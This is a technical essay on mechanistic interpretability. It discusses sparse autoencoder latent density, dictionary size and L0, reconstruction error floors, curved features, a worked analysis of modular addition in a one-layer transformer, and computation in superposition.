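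The subspace-removal experiment on Gemma 2 2B makes his worry more serious, because it found that something in the activations causes dense latents. JumpReLU latents can't tile a straight line, so if a variable is straight and always present, an SAE under the penalty has two main ways to make its latents rarer. It can raise their thresholds, but for a normally distributed variable, a pair of opposite latents with a density of 10% each leaves 35% of the variance unreconstructed. Or it can combine the variable with something else, for example in a latent that responds only when the variable is high and the text is computer code. This would keep more of the variance but obscure the variable. Finding out which happened would help settle the dispute, and the same question applies to frequency penalties in methods that split weights instead of activations.

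### Larger dictionaries

Increasing the dictionary size reduces the average density almost automatically. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity coefficient. Dividing each L0 by the number of latents gives the average density:

| Latents | L0 | Average density | Squared error |
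|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.71% | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.086% | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% | 1.14 |

The average density falls by a factor of about 100, while L0 rises by only a quarter.

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the network's true parts. Leask and colleagues call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no part divides further. To test for completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 has nothing similar. Other latents increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, so the researchers had to replace the smaller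 SAE's corresponding latents with them.

Some of the duplicates come from *feature splitting*, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. But other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they combine those latents rather than split them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two. A large SAE could use nine, one for each pair of colour and shape, so the same square would activate only one.

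A *meta-SAE* is an SAE trained on the directions that another SAE's latents write, to look for latents that combine simpler parts. One meta-SAE, trained on the 49,152-latent SAE, had 2,304 entries and used about four for each latent. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

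This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs aren't atomic, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in their directions. The parts also come from another sparse dictionary, whose size the researchers had to choose. They conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical parts and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

### When L0 is wrong

L0 is also a choice, and a poor one can corrupt the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. Their simplest case had five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of examples, so that two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then initialized another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained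 a positive component of the correlated feature, or a negative component when the correlation was negative.

If two features often occur together and the SAE can't activate a latent for each, it reconstructs the input better with a latent that mixes them, writing one plus a little of the other. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. Judging SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed L0, as most comparisons do, would therefore favor the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it.

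When L0 was too high, the SAE also mixed features, but it still learned many of them correctly. When L0 was too low, every latent was less accurate, especially those for frequent features. The researchers propose checking L0 by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between the directions that latents write, which was lowest at the true L0 in their artificial data. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 that this method selects also gave the best results when small groups of latents were used to detect known concepts. The researchers conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

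Always-present variables use up part of L0 on every token. If a dozen such variables each need one active latent, an SAE with an L0 of 32 has only 20 left for everything else. Cutting L0 further could push the always-present variables into the latents for rarer features that correlate with them. The SAE would then have fewer dense latents, but the variables would still be present, spread across the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test features that are always active, though all five features in their small example are dense by the 10% rule.

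### Comparing dictionaries with neurons

Individual neurons form a basis that needs no training. Researchers largely abandoned them because most respond to many unrelated things, but two 2026 papers make them a useful reference for learned dictionaries. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders, which approximate how a layer of neurons transforms its input. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and counted each neuron's positive and negative values as separate units. They then looked for transcoder features that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron.

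In the late layers of the Gemma models, *neuron features*, the transcoder features that match individual neurons, make up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter model, but they account for 58% to 83% of all activations. On average, they are active more than ten times as often as the other features. The frequently active features in a transcoder's dictionary therefore largely correspond to the network's own neurons. The measured density of a neuron feature can still differ from that of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as the neuron it matches.

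At most dictionary sizes, neuron features also made up more than half of the features that appeared in both of two transcoders trained from different random starting weights. Widening the dictionary from about 32,000 features to a million raised the number of these shared features only from 9,800 to 22,000. Starting the transcoder at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of features that read roughly the same direction as a neuron from 11% to 92% and made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the loss evidently doesn't determine which dictionary training finds.

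Transcoders do better than neurons on some measures. They reconstruct the layer's output better, although a model that uses only the most active neurons and a trained linear correction matches the original model's predictions more closely. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature fired on its phrase 76% of the time, while the chosen neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network itself represents such specific features.

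In Gemma 3 4B, eight transcoder features for character counting have a clear peak at some position in the line. Seven of them follow the response of a single neuron, so the tiling isn't just an artefact of the dictionary. The tiling doesn't prove that the underlying representation is curved, because these neurons multiply two weighted sums, and the product can be positive only where both sums are, which can be a stretch in the middle of a straight line.

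*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer language model, trained on children's stories, whose true dictionary is known by design. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active on a token, and most of the neurons are easy to interpret. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving both the correct dictionary size and the correct L0. The SAE explained about 96% of the variance in the layer's output, but the average cosine similarity between the direction a neuron writes and the closest SAE latent was 0.465. The transcoder, which also uses the layer's input, reached 0.709.

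An SAE can therefore contain mostly the wrong parts even when its size and L0 are right and its reconstruction error is low. These numbers come from one small, unusual model and may not carry over to ordinary networks. But if an SAE can't recover known sparse parts under such favourable conditions, the density of its latents is weak evidence about the density of the network's own parts. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. So a similar computation can look dense or sparse depending on which neurons carry it out.

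### Counting bits

Density, L0 and dictionary size rank codes differently, so a single scale for comparing codes would help. One candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to write down each activation vector to a given accuracy, plus the bits for the dictionary.

Measured in bits, tiling a line with ten equal bins doesn't look like an improvement over using two opposite latents. Identifying one of the ten bins takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. With the two latents, identifying the active one takes 1 bit, and specifying its value to one of five levels takes another 2.3. Both methods use the same number of bits and are equally accurate, although their densities differ by a factor of five.

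The four yes-or-no variables are harder to compare, because the answer depends on how we write the latents down. A simple scheme treats each latent as independent and spends

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits to say whether a latent of density $p$ is active. The eight latents then cost 8 bits and the sixteen cost 5.4, so the combinations win. But if the scheme uses the fact that exactly one latent in each pair is active, the eight latents cost only 4 bits. The sixteen also cost 4 bits if the scheme names the single active one. The SAE could even put the "no" answers into its bias and keep only four latents, which cost 4 bits under the simple scheme too.

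The number of bits per token that the dictionary adds depends on how much text we describe. Suppose each direction takes 16,000 bits. A lookup table for twenty variables then takes about 17 billion bits, which adds 17 bits per token over a billion tokens but only 0.017 over a trillion. One latent per variable would take just 320,000 bits. Without a stated amount of text, we can't say how strongly description length counts against lookup tables.

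The coding scheme also determines how much dense latents add to the description length. If identifying any one of a dictionary's $m$ latents takes $\log_2 m$ bits, each activation adds the same amount, as it does with the ordinary sparsity penalty. With $H(p)$, a latent that is always active takes no bits to identify, and only its value must be encoded. Splitting a latent with a density of 50% into five with 10% each raises the number of bits needed to identify them from 1 to 2.3, whereas the penalty with the squared term falls from 3.0λ to 1.0λ. The split could still shorten the total description if the five latents needed less precise values, as bins do. Otherwise, this form of description length is shorter when an always-present variable is left in one piece.

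Even a good code for activation vectors may not give a simple account of what the network does with them. Bushnaq defended the standard penalty partly because of its link to description length, but also suspects that it isn't the right measure for understanding models. In the character-count example, Gurnee and colleagues describe how the model detects the end of a line either as many interactions between count latents and width latents, or as one curve rotating onto another. They call the extra length of the latent-by-latent account a "complexity tax", which the number of bits per activation vector doesn't include.

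## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

No SAE for a large language model reconstructs the activation vectors exactly, and each increase in dictionary size removes less of the remaining error. If the error levels off above zero, part of the activation vector may have no sparse description. This pattern is the strongest apparent evidence that sparse explanation has a limit.

### The constant in the scaling law

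Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on a late layer of GPT-4 and fitted their error as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number $k$ active on each token:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

An error of 1 means doing no better than always outputting the average activation vector. The first term shrinks toward zero as the dictionary grows, but the second depends only on $k$. The fitted coefficients give

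$$\alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

With 32 active latents, $B$ is about 0.20. Taken at face value, this means that a dictionary of any size could explain at most about 80% of the variance with 32 latents per token.

However, none of the SAEs came close to this limit, so the constant is extrapolated from a bend in the curve. The largest SAE had 16 million latents. For that size and $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of 0.30, a third of which comes from the power law. Halving the power-law part would take about 70 times as many latents, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 24 trillion latents.

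The extrapolation assumes that the power law continues for features rarer than any the SAEs have found, and that training still works at those sizes. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, and Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break, because each latent would otherwise get almost no training signal. The formula also holds only for small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

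Gao and colleagues were initially unsure whether to include a constant, but doing so substantially improved the fit. They guess that activations contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. They expect noise to follow a power law with an exponent close to zero, which is hard to distinguish from a constant. If the vectors fill $D$ dimensions evenly and the SAE rebuilds each one from the nearest of $n$ entries, the squared error falls roughly as $n^{-2/D}$. When $D$ is 1,000, a thousand times as many entries would reduce the error by only 1.4%. The error would still approach zero as $n$ grows, because an infinitely wide SAE could have an entry for every possible vector. $B(k)$ therefore can't be a strict limit for dictionaries of unlimited size, although it may be one in practice.

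The model performs worse without the part of its activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with reconstructions from the largest SAE, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. On a more common measure, which compares this loss with the loss when the whole vector is set to zero, the same SAE scores 98.2%.

### Splitting the error in two

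*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied SAE reconstruction errors using public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activation vectors. It left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, so that position would not affect the results.

The error is $e(x) = x - \text{SAE}(x)$. The researchers fitted a vector $a$ to predict its squared length and a matrix $M$ to predict the error vector itself, leaving constant offsets aside:

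$$a \cdot x \approx \|e(x)\|^2, \qquad Mx \approx e(x).$$

They report that, on vectors not used for fitting, the first predictor explained 70–95% of the variance, though their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few and last few layers. The second explained 15–72%, and less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. The second predictor does more than correct the length of the reconstructions, which are about 10% too short in the Gemma SAEs. If it only corrected length, $Mx$ would point along $x$, but the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.5.

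Engels and colleagues call $Mx$ the linear error and $e(x) - Mx$ the nonlinear error. They measure the nonlinear part as the share of the variance in $x$ that neither the SAE nor the linear predictor explains:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \text{SAE}(x) + Mx\big).$$

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error fell when L0 rose. In two other layers of each model, it also fell somewhat with dictionary size, though few SAEs were available there. If the middle-layer trend continues, the nonlinear error would be part of the floor. Some linear error would also remain at any dictionary size, because the curve fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear part.

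### Whether the two parts differ in kind

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equally large for one SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, so Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the supposedly nonlinear part did only slightly worse. It still explained 41% of the variance, compared with 46% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability.

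Engels and colleagues also tested how well a linear function of $x$ predicts the squared length of each part. Suppose a vector is a sum of on-or-off features at right angles, with directions $y_i$ and strengths $s_i$. Each active feature adds $s_i^2$ to the squared length, so the vector's dot product with $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ equals its squared length. The nonlinear error scored notably lower on this test than the linear error, which they take as a sign that it isn't a sparse sum of the model's features. But an always-present variable can also score low. If $q$ varies symmetrically around zero, no linear function of $q$ can predict $q^2$, because $q$ and $-q$ have the same square.

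Adding the parts of the error back to the reconstruction one at a time restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to each part's size. This shows that the nonlinear error harms performance, but not that the model stores anything there, because adding it back would also undo the SAE's mistakes.

They tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear error. The first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best latents, using the same number per token (L0) as before. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. A weak encoder is therefore probably not the main cause, although the search was still limited by the original dictionary and L0.

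The second attempt used SAEs on the components that feed into layer 20. Their outputs predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is hard to interpret because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that output.

### What could produce each part

A linear predictor can locate an error in activation space without identifying what kind of content is there. If an SAE ignores a direction $v$ entirely, its error along $v$ is $(v \cdot x)\,v$, an exact linear function of $x$, whether $v$ carries a rare feature, an always-present variable or noise.

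Some of the linear error surely comes from features that no latent has learned yet. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) cite the example of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list every London borough, although an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary could learn the missing features, but a dense subspace of the kind found in Gemma 2 2B might leave linear error at any dictionary size.

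A perfectly linear variable can produce nonlinear error. Two opposite latents with a density of 10% each leave 35% of a normally distributed variable's variance unreconstructed, because neither passes its threshold when the variable is near its average. The best linear predictor explains 35% of that error, and the rest, 23% of the variable's variance, counts as nonlinear error. Lowering the thresholds would remove it but raise L0, which would fit the finding that the nonlinear part falls when L0 rises.

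Noise can contribute to either part of the error. In directions the SAE ignores, noise is linear error, but much less of it is linear where it overlaps with a learned feature. Suppose the SAE rebuilds such a feature exactly and omits noise that makes up a tenth of the variance along the feature's direction. A linear predictor then explains only a tenth of the error's variance in that direction, because it can't separate the noise from the feature.

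Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of features not yet learned, a dense component of the activation vector, and mistakes the SAE makes when estimating the features it has learned. They hypothesise that the nonlinear error consists mostly of these mistakes, and that any dense component is mostly in the linear error. They tested this by feeding an SAE's reconstructions back through it, which gave them inputs with known features. They added noise to the SAE's input to imitate a dense component, or to its output to imitate mistakes. Their estimates of the dense component and the mistakes correlated with the amounts of noise added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method did not work as expected on sums of random directions, so it may depend on details of real dictionaries.

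If their hypothesis is right, the SAE itself causes most of the nearly constant part of the error. The linear error that remains in very large dictionaries would then be better evidence of dense structure in the model, but nobody has measured it directly.

### Training on medical text only

The error also depends on the text used to train the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs across the range of L0.

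For the 9B model, a linear predictor explained less of the medical SAEs' error, and the nonlinear measure was higher. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that these SAEs had learned most of the linear structure in medical text, and that the remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear. But their formula measures nonlinear error as a share of the activation vector's variance, not as a share of the error. If they applied the formula as written, the nonlinear error grew even though the total error shrank.

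The improvement may occur because a dictionary of a given size has fewer topics to cover. It may also occur because a narrow, uniformly formatted corpus makes some variables nearly constant, so the bias can absorb them. In either case, two SAE families for the same layer of the same model leave different amounts of error and divide it differently, so an error floor fitted to one of them can't be a property of the model alone.

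### Curved features

If activation vectors lie on curved surfaces, flat pieces will fit them imperfectly. On spheres of dimension 6 to 8, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss fell as a power of the number of latents, with an exponent of about 0.05, and was still falling at 10,000 latents. At that rate, ten times as many latents reduce the loss by 11%, and such a slow decline could easily look like a constant in a noisy fit.

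When the distance from the centre varied, the early plateau came at about two latents per dimension, enough for an opposite pair along each axis. These pairs can represent every point in the space, but they need several active latents, which adds to the sparsity penalty in the loss. The plateau therefore doesn't show that any point is impossible to reconstruct.

If SAEs for real networks used huge numbers of latents to cover curves, many latents would write in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the one SAE they examined more closely, the neighbours of these latents never activated in over 250 million tokens, so those pairs weren't covering a curve.

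In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked in the scaling law for signs of curvature. They fitted the law to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes, too few to fit a constant, but six layers, three in each model, had more. Among those three layers in each model, the ones with higher fitted constants also had higher curvature and intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which nearby activation vectors vary. Either measure alone would match the order of the constants in both models by chance one time in 36.

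Including the constant also raises the fitted exponent in the three layers of the 2B model, from between 0.12 and 0.23 to between 0.38 and 0.40. A curve with a constant generally fitted better than the alternatives, which included a sum of two power laws. But the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries received less training relative to their size, so some of the levelling off may reflect unfinished training. Engels and colleagues used the same SAEs for their scaling results, so the same doubt applies to their nearly constant nonlinear error.

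Zaher and colleagues estimate curvature by fitting a flat space to each point's 30 nearest neighbours, then to its 200 nearest, and measuring the increase in unexplained variance. Thirty neighbours can vary in at most 30 directions, so flat noise in hundreds of dimensions would also give a positive value. The measure may therefore partly reflect noise, which is another possible cause of the floor.

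Their synthetic experiment avoids this problem. They generated 150 surfaces of known dimension and curvature in a 128-dimensional space, and trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at a time. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces essentially perfectly. On surfaces of dimension 7 or higher, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with dictionary size. Curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest size. On surfaces of lower dimension, 32 latents are enough to span both the flat directions at a point and the directions in which the surface bends away.

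This is good evidence that curvature can leave an apparent floor on the error, but it doesn't show that the floor would persist as the dictionary grows. A flat patch misses a curved surface by an amount proportional to the square of the patch's width. Halving the width therefore cuts the squared error by a factor of 16, but covering a surface of dimension $d$ then takes about $2^d$ times as many patches. This is impractical for large $d$, but there is no fixed lower limit on the error. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether their "geometric wall" would remain in an infinitely wide dictionary.

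A curved feature can be simple. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a twisting curve through six dimensions, but the count itself is a single number. A dictionary that allows curved parts could represent it with one part, so any error an ordinary SAE makes in reconstructing it comes from using straight directions.

### What would show a floor in the model

To show that an error floor comes from the model, researchers would have to find it with very different dictionaries, including some with curved parts and some with an added dense linear map. Each should be trained to convergence at several sizes and L0 values. If their errors on the same activation vectors levelled off at the same value, the floor would be hard to attribute to any one design. The comparison would also need a limit on total description length, including the dictionary, because a large enough lookup table could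 otherwise always remove the error.

The next step would be to find out whether the model uses the remaining error. One test is to replace the error on each token with the error from an unrelated token. If the model's predictions barely change, the error is effectively noise. If they get much worse, the error carries information that the model uses and that none of the dictionaries could describe within the limit.

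Even zero reconstruction error would not show that a dictionary had found the right parts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly reconstruct a signal that always lies along one direction $v$, if they can use at least two latents per token. In one construction, two active latents write along directions at equal angles on either side of $v$, so their sideways components cancel. If the angle is 80 degrees, neither latent's direction is close to $v$, and removing one latent leaves a squared error about eight times the squared length of the signal.

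Even a floor that passed all these tests would show a limit on describing activation vectors sparsely, not on splitting computations. Ten latents can perfectly represent ten independent yes-or-no variables, even if the next layer computes their parity. Conversely, a network that added random noise to every activation vector could have a high floor while computing nothing more complicated than addition. To show that a computation can't be split, we would need a lower bound on the size of any faithful account built from a stated set of parts, which reconstruction error doesn't provide.

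## Computations that use every neuron

The best-understood computation that involves nearly all of a network's neurons can be explained in one line, even though such a computation seems like a good candidate for one that can't be split. Small networks perform it when they add two numbers modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by that prime.

### Adding on a circle

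In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add two numbers modulo 59. Its attention is fixed and gives both numbers equal weight, so the neurons must perform the rest of the computation. After training on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, the network gave the correct answer for all 3,481.

Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had already worked out, in two studies from 2023, how such networks represent numbers. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $ka$, by storing $\cos(ka)$ and $\sin(ka)$. The frequency $k$ is a whole number of turns divided by 59, so adding 59 to a number leads back to the same point. Adding angles is then the same as adding modulo 59, and the network can score each possible answer $c$ by

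$$\cos(k(a+b-c)),$$

which is highest for the correct one. The nearest wrong answer on the circle still scores 0.994 of the maximum, so the network adds up the scores from a handful of frequencies. The main model in the study uses four.

There are two known ways to get these scores. The "clock" algorithm multiplies the stored values, using the identity $\cos(k(a+b)) = \cos(ka)\cos(kb) - \sin(ka)\sin(kb)$. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points on the circle, which gives

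$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

This vector lies along half the angle of the sum, so the neurons have to double the angle. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre, so almost no signal is left.

Nanda and colleagues treated the layer of neurons as a black box. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this doesn't explain how.

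### One sample per neuron

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly with one frequency. Write $u$ for $k(a+b)/2$ and $v$ for $kc$, and leave out the factor that depends on $a-b$, since it is the same for every neuron with that frequency. Neuron $i$ then computes roughly $\text{ReLU}(\cos(u+\phi_i))$ and adds this to the score of answer $c$ with a weight proportional to $\cos(v+2\phi_i)$. The angle $\phi_i$ is the neuron's phase, and the phases in each group lie all around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral:

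$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}(\cos(u+\phi))\cos(v+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2u-v).$$

Since $2u - v$ equals $k(a+b-c)$, the right-hand side is the score the network needs.

To derive the formula, substitute $\theta = u + \phi$. The second cosine becomes

$$\cos(v-2u+2\theta) = \cos(2u-v)\cos 2\theta + \sin(2u-v)\sin 2\theta.$$

The sine term integrates to zero, because $\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta)$ has the same value at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ while $\sin 2\theta$ changes sign. The ReLU also removes the half of the circle where $\cos\theta$ is negative, which leaves

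$$\cos(2u-v)\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos 2\theta\,d\theta = \cos(2u-v)\cdot\tfrac12\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}(\cos\theta+\cos 3\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The last integral is $2 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac43$, and half of that is $\tfrac23$.

Each neuron supplies one sample of the curve, as in a school exercise that estimates an area with rectangles. We can calculate how many samples are enough if the phases are evenly spaced. The ReLU of a cosine is a sum of waves,

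$$\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \tfrac1\pi + \tfrac12\cos\theta + \tfrac2\pi\Big(\tfrac{\cos 2\theta}{3} - \tfrac{\cos 4\theta}{15} + \tfrac{\cos 6\theta}{35} - \cdots\Big),$$

and only the $\cos 2\theta$ wave carries the signal. With an even number $N$ of samples, the largest wave that gets mistaken for it is $\cos((N-2)\theta)$. For eight neurons this is $\cos 6\theta$, whose size relative to the signal is $\tfrac{1}{35}\div\tfrac13 = \tfrac{3}{35}$, or 8.6%. Other waves add smaller errors, and all of them line up when $u = v = 0$ and one neuron has a phase of zero.

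| Evenly spaced neurons | Leading error | All errors combined, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.6% | 17.8% |
| 16 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 32 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

In the main model, neighbouring phases at one frequency are 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons at that frequency. Deleting one neuron changes the integral by at most about 0.054, or 8% of the signal's maximum of 2/3. On half of all inputs the deletion changes almost nothing, because the neuron is off. Deleting a neuron therefore makes the approximation slightly worse without removing any identifiable part of the addition.

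Each neuron in this network is active on about half of all inputs, so roughly 256 of the 512 are active at once, and each contributes a little to the score of nearly every answer. The formula explains the neurons as a group. It reduces each neuron's 256 incoming and outgoing weights to a frequency, a phase and a width, where the width is the neuron's share of the integral.

### What the proof covers

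Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to check. Running the network on every input always works as a check, but it uses no understanding of the network. They wanted an error bound they could compute from the weights alone, in a number of steps proportional to the number of parameters.

Each neuron corresponds to a rectangle whose height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at any point, the rectangle's height differs from the curve's by at most twice the distance from that point to the neuron's phase. Adding up these errors over all the rectangles, plus a small allowance because the output phases aren't exactly double the input phases, gives a bound on the total error that holds for every input.

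| Frequency (turns per 59) | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The errors are given as fractions of the integral's average size, so a bound below 1 improves on assuming that the neurons output nothing. But the bounds are about 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors, because they add up the worst case for every rectangle, while the errors from crowded and sparse stretches of the circle partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate that cancellation efficiently.

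The proof also covers only part of the network. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the bound applies to the absolute-value half. The linear half is easy to describe separately, but it also affects the scores. There is no bound yet on the final scores of the full network, including the neurons' biases and the residual connection around them.

One of the remaining puzzles has a partial answer. The network's final scores fit the clock formula ($R^2$ of 0.98) better than the pizza formula (0.86), even though its neurons carry out the pizza algorithm. The researchers trace this to a weaker component in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Considered on its own, it contributes

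$$-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos(k(a-b))\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

This supports the right answer most strongly when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza algorithm is weak.

Some networks were less regular than the main one. Of 151 networks that differed in their random seeds, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched. Those 100 networks contained 358 frequency groups, 295 of which had an actual error below 10%. The analysis also took a lot of manual mathematics, and the researchers say it would need automated tools to be practical elsewhere.

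A network with 3,481 neurons could compute addition modulo 59 sparsely, using a lookup table in which each pair of numbers has its own neuron, active on one input in 3,481. But we would learn nothing about addition from it. The trained network has about a seventh as many neurons, so pairs have to share neurons.

### More functions than neurons

In *computation in superposition*, a network computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons by spreading each function over many neurons and using each neuron for many functions. Like superposition in storage, this method relies on sparse inputs.

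Suppose a network must compute the AND of every pair of 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, with usually only two on at a time. There are 499,500 pairs but only 10,000 neurons. Each neuron adds up a random tenth of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if at least two of its inputs are on. About 100 neurons read both inputs in any given pair, and their average output is 1 when both are on. If only one of the pair is on, together with some third input, about ten of those 100 neurons also read the third input, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. A later layer could remove such small errors with a threshold.

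Each neuron in this example takes part in about 4,950 different ANDs. So a short description of any single neuron would not be useful, even though each function is as simple as possible and the rule for reading it out can be stated in one sentence.

Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems including pairwise logical operations and permutations, computing $m'$ functions takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons and $m'\log m'$ parameters. They also construct an error-free network that comes within a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$ of the minimum number of neurons.

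The limit follows from a counting argument. There are $m'!$ ways to rearrange $m'$ items, so specifying one takes about $m'\log_2 m'$ bits, which the parameters must store. A weight matrix between two layers of $n$ neurons has $n^2$ entries, so $n$ must be at least about $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$. For a million functions, ignoring constants, the minimum is about 20 million parameters and 4,500 neurons. Adler and Shavit point out that this also limits how much anyone can shrink a model, or zero out its weights, without reducing what it can express.

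### Whether training finds such solutions

A designed network shows only that computation in superposition is possible. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* designs a network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names, and finds that a trained network only partly uses the same mechanism. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute every pairwise AND with too few neurons. He reports dense circuits, although the theoretical constructions for this task are sparse. So a dense solution doesn't prove that a task has no sparse one.

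In a better-known test case that turned out to be misleading, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero on any example. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 0.083 per nonzero input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

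Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network stores its inputs in random, slightly overlapping directions. As a result, its residual connection leaks a little of each input into the other outputs, and the neurons can reduce the error by correcting the leak. The researchers rewrote the target as

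$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}x_j,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the leak. For small $M$, the error fell almost linearly as they made $M$ larger. With $M$ set to zero, the network no longer beat the strategy of ignoring half the inputs. They also took a network trained with the leak and continued its training without it, and the error immediately rose to at least that of the simple strategy. The network's advantage therefore came from the leak rather than from sharing neurons between ReLUs.

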